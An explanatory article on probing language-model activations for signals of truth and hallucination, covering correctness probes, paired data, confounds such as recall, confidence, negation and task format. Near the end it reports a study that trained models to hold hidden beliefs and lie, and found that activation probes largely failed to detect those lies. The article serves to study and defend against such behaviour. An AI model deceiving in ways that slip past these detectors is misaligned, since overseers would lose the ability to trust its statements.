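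Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended the approach to models that take video as well as text. Their stories take place on a small grid with three rooms and two agents, where closing a door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers to the last ones tracked the agent's belief, whereas Zhu and colleagues found only a small group. Li and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the grid world, which suggests that the number of heads carrying a belief signal depends heavily on the stories. They trained and validated their probes on only 148 samples. With hundreds of heads tested, a few would be likely to score high by chance, though probably not as many as they report.

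## What does a probe trained on correct and hallucinated answers recover?

Multiple-choice probes rely on a short list of options, which most questions don't have. For these questions, researchers usually train a correctness probe, which predicts whether an answer is correct. It recovers less than a multiple-choice probe does. For example, if a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, ruling that answer out still leaves Canberra, Melbourne and Perth.

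### How researchers train a correctness probe

Orgad and colleagues followed the usual procedure with four models and ten datasets. Each model answered the questions in its own words, always picking the most likely next token. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, mostly using automatic rules, and dropped refusals, which are easy to recognise. They then stored activations from every layer at several token positions and trained a linear probe on each combination of layer and position. They used a validation set to choose the best layer for each position and measured the AUROC on the remaining questions.

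The validation set matters because picking the best of many layers inflates its score. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement is off by about 0.02 at random. If these errors are independent, the highest measured score will typically be about 0.84. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just to choose the layer.

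Many studies take both right and wrong answers from a benchmark instead of having the model generate them. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) calls this a paired-label protocol. The researcher adds a supplied answer to the question, runs the model over the text once and stores the activation at the last token. The label records whether the supplied answer is true, regardless of what the model would have answered. Linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, and almost 1 on HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a passage of relevant facts. These figures are for the best layer on about 80 test items, so they are probably a little too high.

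A probe can do well on a model's own answers just by recognising hard questions, because the model makes more errors on them. This doesn't work on paired data, where each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This explains why two methods that sample several answers and measure how much they vary scored close to 0.5 in Aiersilan's comparison, since they never use the supplied answer. An AUROC of 0.95 on paired data therefore isn't comparable with one of 0.80 on a model's own answers.

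Paired data have their own weakness, because somebody had to write the false answers. On HaluEval-QA, a measure of how widely attention is spread in the first layer reached 0.87 to 0.94. One layer is hardly enough to check a fact, so the false answers probably differ from the true ones in some simpler way, such as their length or the words they share with the passage.

### A shift between two averages

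Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, examined how the activations for true and false answers differ in paired data. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues, and read the last token of each text. These are the average results over the nine combinations:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
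|---|---|
| Only the direction between the two class averages | 0.834 |
| All directions, discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| All directions, plain logistic regression | 0.928 |
| All directions, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| All directions except the one between the averages | 0.499 |

A small example reproduces this pattern. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is t + n, where t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and n is an unrelated property such as the topic. The second entry is n alone. If n is either 2 or −1, there are four possible activations:

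| | n = 2 | n = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| False answer | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The averages differ by (2, 0), so a mean-difference probe uses only the first entry. The true answers score 3 and 0, and the false ones score 1 and −2. The true answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The weights (1, −1) subtract the topic, which gives every true answer a score of 1 and every false one −1, and the AUROC is 1. Deleting the mean-difference direction leaves only the second entry, which takes the same two values in both groups, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

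So the signal can be a shift between averages even though the mean-difference direction alone recovers only part of it. As in the Canberra and Sydney example, that direction does not cancel other signals.

Linear discriminant analysis finds such noise-cancelling weights from the covariance matrix Σ, but it needs a good estimate of that matrix. For an activation with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million separate numbers, and the TruthfulQA set has only 4,135 examples. Some directions will then appear to have almost no spread just by chance, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives them enormous weights. Shrinkage guards against this by replacing Σ with

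(1 − λ)Σ + λvI

where v is the average variance of the entries, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number between 0 and 1. This weakens the estimated relationships between entries. In the example, Σ can't even be inverted, because within each group the two entries vary in exactly the same way. With shrinkage, the weights become a multiple of (1, −(1 − λ)). At λ = 1 this is just the mean-difference direction. At λ = 0.1 it is (1, −0.9), which ranks all four activations correctly.

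In the real data, shrinkage raised the AUROC of discriminant analysis from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap to the best logistic probe. Discriminant analysis uses only each group's average and a spread common to both groups, so this improvement supports the view that the groups differ mainly by a shift.

The collapse to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks, because once both groups have the same average, a logistic probe can do no better on its training data than output a constant. This would happen whatever the labels stood for, even French and English. The comparison with a small neural network is more informative, because the network could also pick up differences in spread or shape. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of the logistic probe's in all nine combinations.

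Lee and colleagues also designed twelve more elaborate detectors. The eleven with scores on the same data range from 0.680 to 0.890, well below 0.952. But several discard most of the activation. One keeps just 12 numbers that describe how the vector's length changes from layer to layer, so its lower score is unsurprising. CLAP, a published method that applies attention across layers, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.928. Stronger regularisation, the penalty on large weights, made a similar difference, raising the logistic probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957 on instruction-tuned versions of the models. Some of the advantage that earlier papers found for complex probes may therefore have come from comparing them with poorly regularised simple ones.

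Lee and colleagues have good reason to limit their conclusions to paired data. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe on paired data reached an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the mean-difference direction from the paired data to the model's own answers, the AUROC fell to 0.477, which is about chance. The mean-difference direction computed from those answers was almost at right angles to the first. Question difficulty may be part of the explanation, since it can't influence the direction in paired data but probably influences it strongly when the model writes its own answers.

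Even within paired data, the direction depends on the dataset. The average cosine between directions from different datasets was 0.12, compared with 0.85 between directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. Lee and colleagues think that different types of hallucination produce different shifts, but differences in how the datasets were written could have the same effect. Text length alone scored at most 0.61, so it doesn't explain the result, but length is only one aspect of style.

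### Before, during and after the answer

At the last token of the question, a probe can only predict whether the model will succeed. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a mean-difference probe there on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier that saw only the text of the question, in the form of a vector from a separate embedding model. The table shows the range of AUROC over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

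| Test questions | Probe on the activation | Classifier on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, so the trivia result alone doesn't show that the activation holds any information about the model's abilities beyond what the question already reveals. The results on people, cities and simple arithmetic are better evidence, because the probe kept working there while the text classifier got much worse.

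The probe's failure on GSM8K shows that a direction learned from trivia doesn't carry over to word problems, but probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on it. The probe also reads the activation before the model starts on the steps of the solution, so any mistakes in those steps haven't happened yet.

The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had the lowest probe scores. The researchers had labelled these answers wrong, so part of the AUROC may come from detecting that a model is about to decline to answer. Questions about famous people, such as Darwin and Einstein, had the highest scores. This suggests that the probe detects something close to confidence or familiarity.

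A single score for a whole answer is of little use when the answer mixes true and false details over several paragraphs. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained probes to classify each name, date or citation as the model writes it. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each of these entities as supported or not. At each token, the probe read an activation from near the end of the network. Only the last digits may be wrong in a phrase like "born in 2002", so the researchers used the highest token score in each entity as the score for that entity.

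On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe on the frozen model reached an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 comes from a detector that also fine-tunes the model. The probe's advantage was less consistent on short trivia answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.92, while the uncertainty of the next-token prediction scored 0.94.

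The linear probe on the 70B model caught 65% of the made-up entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. In a text with 80 real and 20 made-up entities, that means 13 correct flags and 8 false ones. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

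The method also misses false relations between real things, such as a real novel credited to the wrong real author, because the text contains no made-up entity. On long answers, a probe trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers. The loss was under 0.05 when a probe trained on long answers was tested on short ones. The fine-tuned detectors worked almost as well on text written by other models, so they can't depend much on the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

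For short answers, Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best at the answer token on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as they did on Mistral. From the end of the question to the answer token, the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.95 for mathematics, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for trivia. Much of this information is also in the model's output. Without a probe, the lowest token score within the answer gave an AUROC of 0.89 for mathematics and 0.79 for trivia.

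Orgad and colleagues used the same baseline to test how well probes transfer between tasks. Most probes seemed to keep some of their accuracy on other datasets, but they rarely beat the output scores there. The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual question. The researchers counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse as a success, so no transfer score could fall below 0.5.

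### Labels, prompts and model size

The same probe can score differently depending on who labelled the answers and how the researcher asked the questions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied these choices one at a time, using seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

Srey and colleagues compared labels from three automatic methods: Rouge, which measures word overlap with the reference answer; AlignScore, a model that scores factual consistency; and a language model used as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. This fits the earlier point about exact wording, but a probe can learn a judge's systematic mistakes just as it can learn formatting. Srey and colleagues say their results show agreement with the chosen labels.

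Srey and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by having models answer multiple-choice questions directly, after one sentence of reasoning, or after a longer explanation. Probes were generally weakest after one sentence of reasoning, although it didn't make the models' answers less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss, and its probes sometimes matched or beat those for direct answers. Srey and colleagues suggest that single sentences of reasoning follow a stock pattern and add little information about correctness. They recommend direct answers as the default, but reasoning improved both the answers and the probe in one case, Gemma-3-12B on a set of mathematics problems.

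A few hundred labels were enough to train the probes, with only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 examples. When the input was a full activation, more complex classifiers hardly improved on linear ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the advantage of full activations shrank, and performance fell less with compact summaries such as the probabilities of the model's top ten tokens. The hardest test was to train probes on short benchmark answers and apply them to individual claims from long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The probes kept some useful signal, but results were modest, and several combinations of probe and subject came close to chance.

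Probes generally work somewhat better on larger models. Lee and colleagues tested 25 models on paired data, and the AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. Their figures contain exceptions to the monotonic rise they describe. On one of the dialogue sets, Llama-3.1 scored 0.970 at 8 billion parameters and 0.965 at 70 billion. They did not test models with more than 400 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the signal is equally simple in those models. Larger models also get more answers right, so a better probe result doesn't imply that a model contains more knowledge than appears in its answers.

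### Ranking answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues claim that language models encode more information about the truth than their answers reflect. They sampled 30 answers to each question, scored each answer with a correctness probe and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose overall, and it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

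Part of the gain results from how the researchers defined these groups. If a model usually gets a question wrong, its default answer will nearly always be wrong, so choosing an answer another way can hardly lower accuracy. On questions that the model usually answered correctly, the gain was minimal. It is also hard to predict from an activation that a model will keep repeating the same mistake. Probes for that kind of error reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67, while probes for questions on which the model gave many different answers reached 0.84 to 0.90. This suggests that correctness probes detect uncertainty more easily than confident error.

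Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into something one can measure. For a given question, they form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activation for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

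The paper illustrates this with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called B58. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
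| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are all below 0.5, so the usual yes-or-no threshold would classify all six candidates as wrong. A ranking can therefore contain information that is lost when each answer is classified separately. The example doesn't prove knowledge, though, because ranking answers that share a word with the question above those that don't would also order every pair correctly.

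The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model label them, and added the true answer if it was missing. No person or object in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe couldn't have learned the tested facts during training.

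On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best external score. If the external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B. The best external score was the probability of "True", which also scores a supplied answer, so the gap isn't just the difference between recognising an answer and producing it. But as in the multiple-choice experiments, only the probe was trained on labelled examples, which may account for some of the gap.

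The probe sometimes recognized a correct answer that the model never produced. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer by hand, the probe scored it above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%.

Chance can explain few of these cases, since a random ranking would put the true answer first among a hundred wrong candidates only about 1% of the time. But the true answer came from a database of real people and companies, while the wrong answers came from random sampling and may include names that don't exist. A probe that scored real names higher would often rank the true answer first. One could test this by adding a false answer from the same database, such as another real author, and checking how often the probe ranks it first.

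The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

Even a perfect ranking would be weaker evidence than reading an unspoken answer from a single activation. To score "Canberra", the researcher adds the word to the text, and the model processes it with the question. The model may then compute a link between them that it didn't compute while producing "Sydney", much as a person can recognise a name they couldn't recall. Each candidate also has its own activation, so a high score for "Canberra" and a low score for "Sydney" don't show that any one activation held both answers.

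The addition experiments avoid this problem because the prompt did not contain the sum. The multiple-choice experiments avoid it only in part. The model had already seen the correct option, although the probe had to pick it out from a single activation. Neither method extends easily to a question such as who wrote a particular book, where researchers can rank any number of candidates but have to supply each one.

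## Does the probe read truth or something that accompanies it?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting something that accompanies correctness rather than truth itself. For example, if a model is usually right about famous people and wrong about obscure ones, a probe can do well by detecting fame.

To tell such a correlate from truth, researchers need cases where the two differ. The table gives an invented case for each of seven possible correlates.

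| Possible correlate | Case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Recall of a learned association | The model answers "Sydney" because its training texts often mention Sydney together with Australia |
| Confidence | The model answers "Sydney" on all of eight attempts |
| Being an answer at all | "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both answers to the question, but only one is right |
| Task format | The true examples all come from one benchmark and the false ones from another |
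| A match between two names, regardless of "not" | "Canberra is not in Australia" is false, although the two names belong together |
| Prominence | Some prompts contain an irrelevant word that strongly affects the activation |
| Standing by an answer | The user asks again and the model repeats "Sydney" |

### Recall

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a strong link it has learned between Obama and Chicago, though the answer is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such errors look like correct recall inside the model. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into unfinished sentences and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. Llama got 3,506 right.

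To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC of different classifiers at separating each kind from correct answers.

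| What the classifier uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

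Page views don't measure anything about the model or its answer, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Because associated errors are only 16% of Llama's mistakes, an overall score would hide the probes' weakness on them. A probe with Llama's last-token scores of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors would still have an AUROC of 0.89 on all errors together (0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93). For the most popular subjects, however, associated errors made up 14% of all answers and unassociated errors 34%, so nearly three in ten mistakes were associated errors, which are hard to detect.

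Some of the contrast follows from how the researchers grouped the errors. They defined unassociated errors by weak reliance on the subject, so any classifier that detects reliance will find them easily. But the researchers didn't use page views to group the errors, and page views show the same contrast, so the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

The scores of 0.69 and 0.63 are also above chance, so the activation contains something besides recall that distinguishes associated errors from correct answers. This could be truth, or the type of question if the model is more accurate on questions about birthplaces than on those about, say, record labels.

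Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only 33%.

Luo and colleagues provide evidence that a probe can respond to more than whether the model recognises the subject of a question. Besides deleting the question, they blocked attention from its key words and grouped answers by whether this changed a correctness probe's prediction. They then took correct answers and replaced the question's subject with one from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. This changed the prediction far more often in the group where blocking attention had changed it,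 and replacing random words had much less effect. In that group, the probe was therefore sensitive to the relation between question and answer.

A probe that detected only associations would also pass this test. Changing the question from Australia to Norway makes "Canberra" wrong, but it also makes the answer unrelated to the country in the question. A test that separates truth from association would keep the answer "Sydney" and change the question from "largest city in Australia" to "capital of Australia".

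Luo and colleagues also report that answers in the question-dependent group were more accurate and concerned better-known subjects. They take this as a sign that the probe uses the question when the model has the relevant knowledge. But the grouping depends on whether the probe's prediction changes when the question is blocked. If blocking the question makes the probe output "wrong" nearly every time, the predictions that change will be those that were "right" before, and most of those answers will be correct. The group's higher accuracy could therefore result from how the answers were grouped.

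The two studies are compatible. Cheang and colleagues show that a probe's high average score can come mostly from detecting errors where the model had little to recall. Luo and colleagues show that a probe reading activations at the answer can also use how well the answer fits the question. Neither study shows that a probe can reliably reject a wrong answer that is strongly linked to the subject.

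### Confidence

A probe that only measures how sure the model is would be little use, because output probabilities already measure that. How much a probe adds to them varies between datasets. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the lowest token score in the answer reached an AUROC of 0.85 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things, compared with 0.89 for a probe. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, the token score reached 0.61 and the probe 0.82.

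In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) removed most of the variation in confidence by looking only at answers the model gave consistently. Three models answered questions from FinQA, which require a short calculation based on company filings. They answered each question once, then eight more times with some randomness. Wang called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of these answers were wrong, depending on the model. The table shows the AUROC for detecting these errors. The output signals are token probabilities and the probability the model gives to "True" when it has to judge its own answer.

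| Model | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

So the probe detects something that these output signals don't contain. But most of its advantage over them is already present before the model starts its answer. At that point there is no answer to check, so the probe is probably detecting questions on which the model tends to make confident mistakes.

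Wang also trained a probe on activations from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. The probe still reached 0.625, although the network had learned nothing, because random weights preserve some information about the words in the text. That figure comes from a pilot with 800 questions and includes unsure answers, so it is only a rough benchmark for the table. Llama's probe scores less than 0.08 higher.

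The probe's advantage over the combined output signals was largest for two types of error. For calculation errors, where the model used the right numbers but got the wrong result, the probe separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output signals. For answers with the wrong sign, the probe's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61. The activation may contain information about the calculation itself. The advantage could also be another effect of question type, since only some questions are prone to sign errors.

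The probe's lead was 0.06 to 0.12 on TAT-QA, a second set of financial questions. Each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors there, and two of the three confidence intervals include zero.

### Being an answer, and the format of the task

Some of the confident "errors" in the financial data were statements that the filing didn't contain the figure. The probe for Qwen3-8B separated these from correct answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. It could do this just by detecting that the model had declined to answer, without measuring truth. Excluding such responses changed the probe's lead over the best output signal by only about 0.01, so they don't explain Wang's main result. But they show how easily a probe can detect whether a text is an answer at all.

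Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, separated being an answer from being the correct answer. They computed two directions from 50 multiple-choice science questions. With h(Q, A) as the activation at the end of question Q and answer A, averaged over the questions, the directions are

standard = h(Q, correct) − h(Q, nothing)

contrastive = h(Q, correct) − h(Q, wrong)

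where h(Q, wrong) is also an average over the wrong options. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

standard = contrastive + [h(Q, wrong) − h(Q, nothing)]

The part in brackets is the change from adding a wrong answer to a bare question. If it is much larger than the contrastive part, the standard direction will mostly reflect the presence of an answer. The researchers used each direction to score the four options of new questions and chose the highest-scoring one. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

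| Model | Model's own probabilities | Standard direction | Contrastive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

The standard direction was much more consistent from question to question than the contrastive one, even though it was close to useless in two of the models. A direction can therefore be strong and stable without marking correct answers. The exception was layer 12 of the Llama model, where the two directions were nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99, and the standard direction chose the correct option 58.0% of the time. So in some layers, the same direction marks both an answer and a correct answer.

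The contrastive direction removes what right and wrong options have in common, but not every difference in how they are written. On TruthfulQA, a direction computed from 50 of the benchmark's questions scored 72% to 81%, while the models' own probabilities scored 29% to 40%. As with the multiple-choice probes, a preference for cautious wording might explain part of the direction's score.

Differences in wording are most harmful when each label comes from its own dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, but the same problem can affect probes for truth. They used 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive tasks (abduction means choosing the best explanation), with each type taken from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100%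 accuracy, but it could equally have been identifying the benchmark.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation was "entirely format-driven". The experiment can't show that, because removing the benchmark also removes the reasoning label. After this step, the three groups have practically the same average activation, so a linear probe has almost nothing left to use, even if the model represents reasoning types perfectly. They acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal. Removing only the number of options and the length would have been more informative.

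Another puzzling figure is the 33.3% accuracy the paper reports for a classifier that sees only the number of options. The abductive tasks have two options and all the others have four, so this classifier should be able to reach about 67%.

The design problem is real even though the regression doesn't measure its size. If all the true statements came from one source and all the false ones from another, a perfect score would not be evidence of a truth signal.

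### Negation

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". The true statements are those where the city and the country belong together, so a probe that detects only this match will be perfect. The word "not" separates the two:

| Statement | Truth τ | Polarity p | Match τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
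| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Polarity is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth affects the activation along two directions, a general one and one that reverses with polarity:

h = τ·t_G + τp·t_P

In affirmative statements, τ and τp are equal, so a probe trained only on those can't separate the directions t_G and t_P and uses both. Suppose its weights are t_G + t_P and the directions are perpendicular. Its score is then τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) on affirmative statements and τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) on negated ones. If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

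In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate probe at each layer on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes began to work on both kinds of statement.

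The lengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, both accounted for about 0.33. After that, t_G became stronger. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of truth directions.

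The early layers probably contain a learned association between a city and a country, much like the recall signal. A statement's truth depends on both whether the city and country match and whether the statement contains "not", which is the same XOR pattern as in correctness probes. A linear probe can read truth only after the model has combined the two, which seems to happen in the middle layers.

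### Prominence

Labels at least push a probe towards truth. Without them, a probe may find whatever feature stands out most. The best-known method of this kind is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It takes a yes-or-no question, adds "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and reads an activation from each. The probe's outputs for the two copies are p₁ and p₂, and training minimises

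(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero if the outputs add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe that detects truth makes both terms zero, but so does any other rule that assigns "yes" to some questions and "no" to the rest. For example, the loss would also be zero for a probe that outputs 1 and 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and 0 and 1 when it doesn't.

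Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved this and tested it. They added one of two random words to prompts about film reviews, and the probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by sentiment. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to follow her opinion.

For a linear probe to do this, the activation has to combine the random word with the added "yes" or "no". Both copies of a question contain the same word, so a probe that read only the word would give both the same output. This combination is another XOR, and the result suggests that models sometimes represent such combinations.

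A prominent feature that partly predicts the labels can mislead a probe trained on them, but a random word won't, because it doesn't predict the labels.

### Standing by an answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested what happens to a correctness probe when the conversation continues. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and Tran trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each answer was right. Tran then kept the probe fixed while a user sent a second message.

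When the user simply asked again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, but their average probe score rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, the score rose by 0.64. When the user got the model to abandon a correct answer, the score fell by 0.35. The last two changes would fit a probe that reads truth, but the first would not. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer.

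These scores come from questions used to train the probe. It had separated right from wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong ones started near 0 and had almost no room to fall. Tran therefore repeated the test with probes that were not trained on the questions. The score for answers that stayed wrong still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B (interval 0.26 to 0.39) and by 0.20 in Llama-3-8B.

The effect didn't replicate in the other four models. It was small and uncertain in Qwen2-7B and negative in Mistral-7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. Most of these analyses were unplanned, and Tran's two preregistered hypotheses failed. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the higher score may come from some general difference between first and second answers that is unrelated to standing by an answer.

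There is better support for the practical warning that a probe trained on first answers may be unreliable later in a conversation. After the user suggested a wrong answer to Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC on unseen questions fell from 0.848 to 0.649. The model's own judgement of whether its answer was true stayed about as good, at 0.852 before and 0.862 after.

A speaker can also state something without believing it. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so, the statement is false but isn't a lie. A lie detector has to compare what the model says with what it believes, so testing one requires knowing the model's beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that developers had trained existing test models to deceive, but often nobody could confirm that the models believed the opposite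 of what they said. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and on new tasks.

The researchers compared two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a language model that read the written reasoning. They first tested these detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, however, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the language model that read the reasoning still did well, averaging 82% accuracy across lies and honest statements. Part of its success came from the researchers' choice of models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. They conclude that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

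The probes may have done well on prompted lies because the prompt contained a reason to lie, and the activation would reflect that. The trained models had no such prompt, which would explain the drop. Alternatively, training may have changed the activations enough that the old probe directions no longer fitted. The drop alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

### Does the probe work on other topics and prompts?

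If a probe reads truth, it should work on topics it wasn't trained on. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) used more than 40 datasets to test whether one flat boundary in activation space, a hyperplane, might separate true from false in every subject. Probes trained on a single task did badly on others, but training on many varied datasets improved the results. Variety should help because a correlate that predicts truth in only some of the datasets becomes less useful to the probe. The probe can still rely on correlates that all the datasets share, such as a strong association between a question and its answer.

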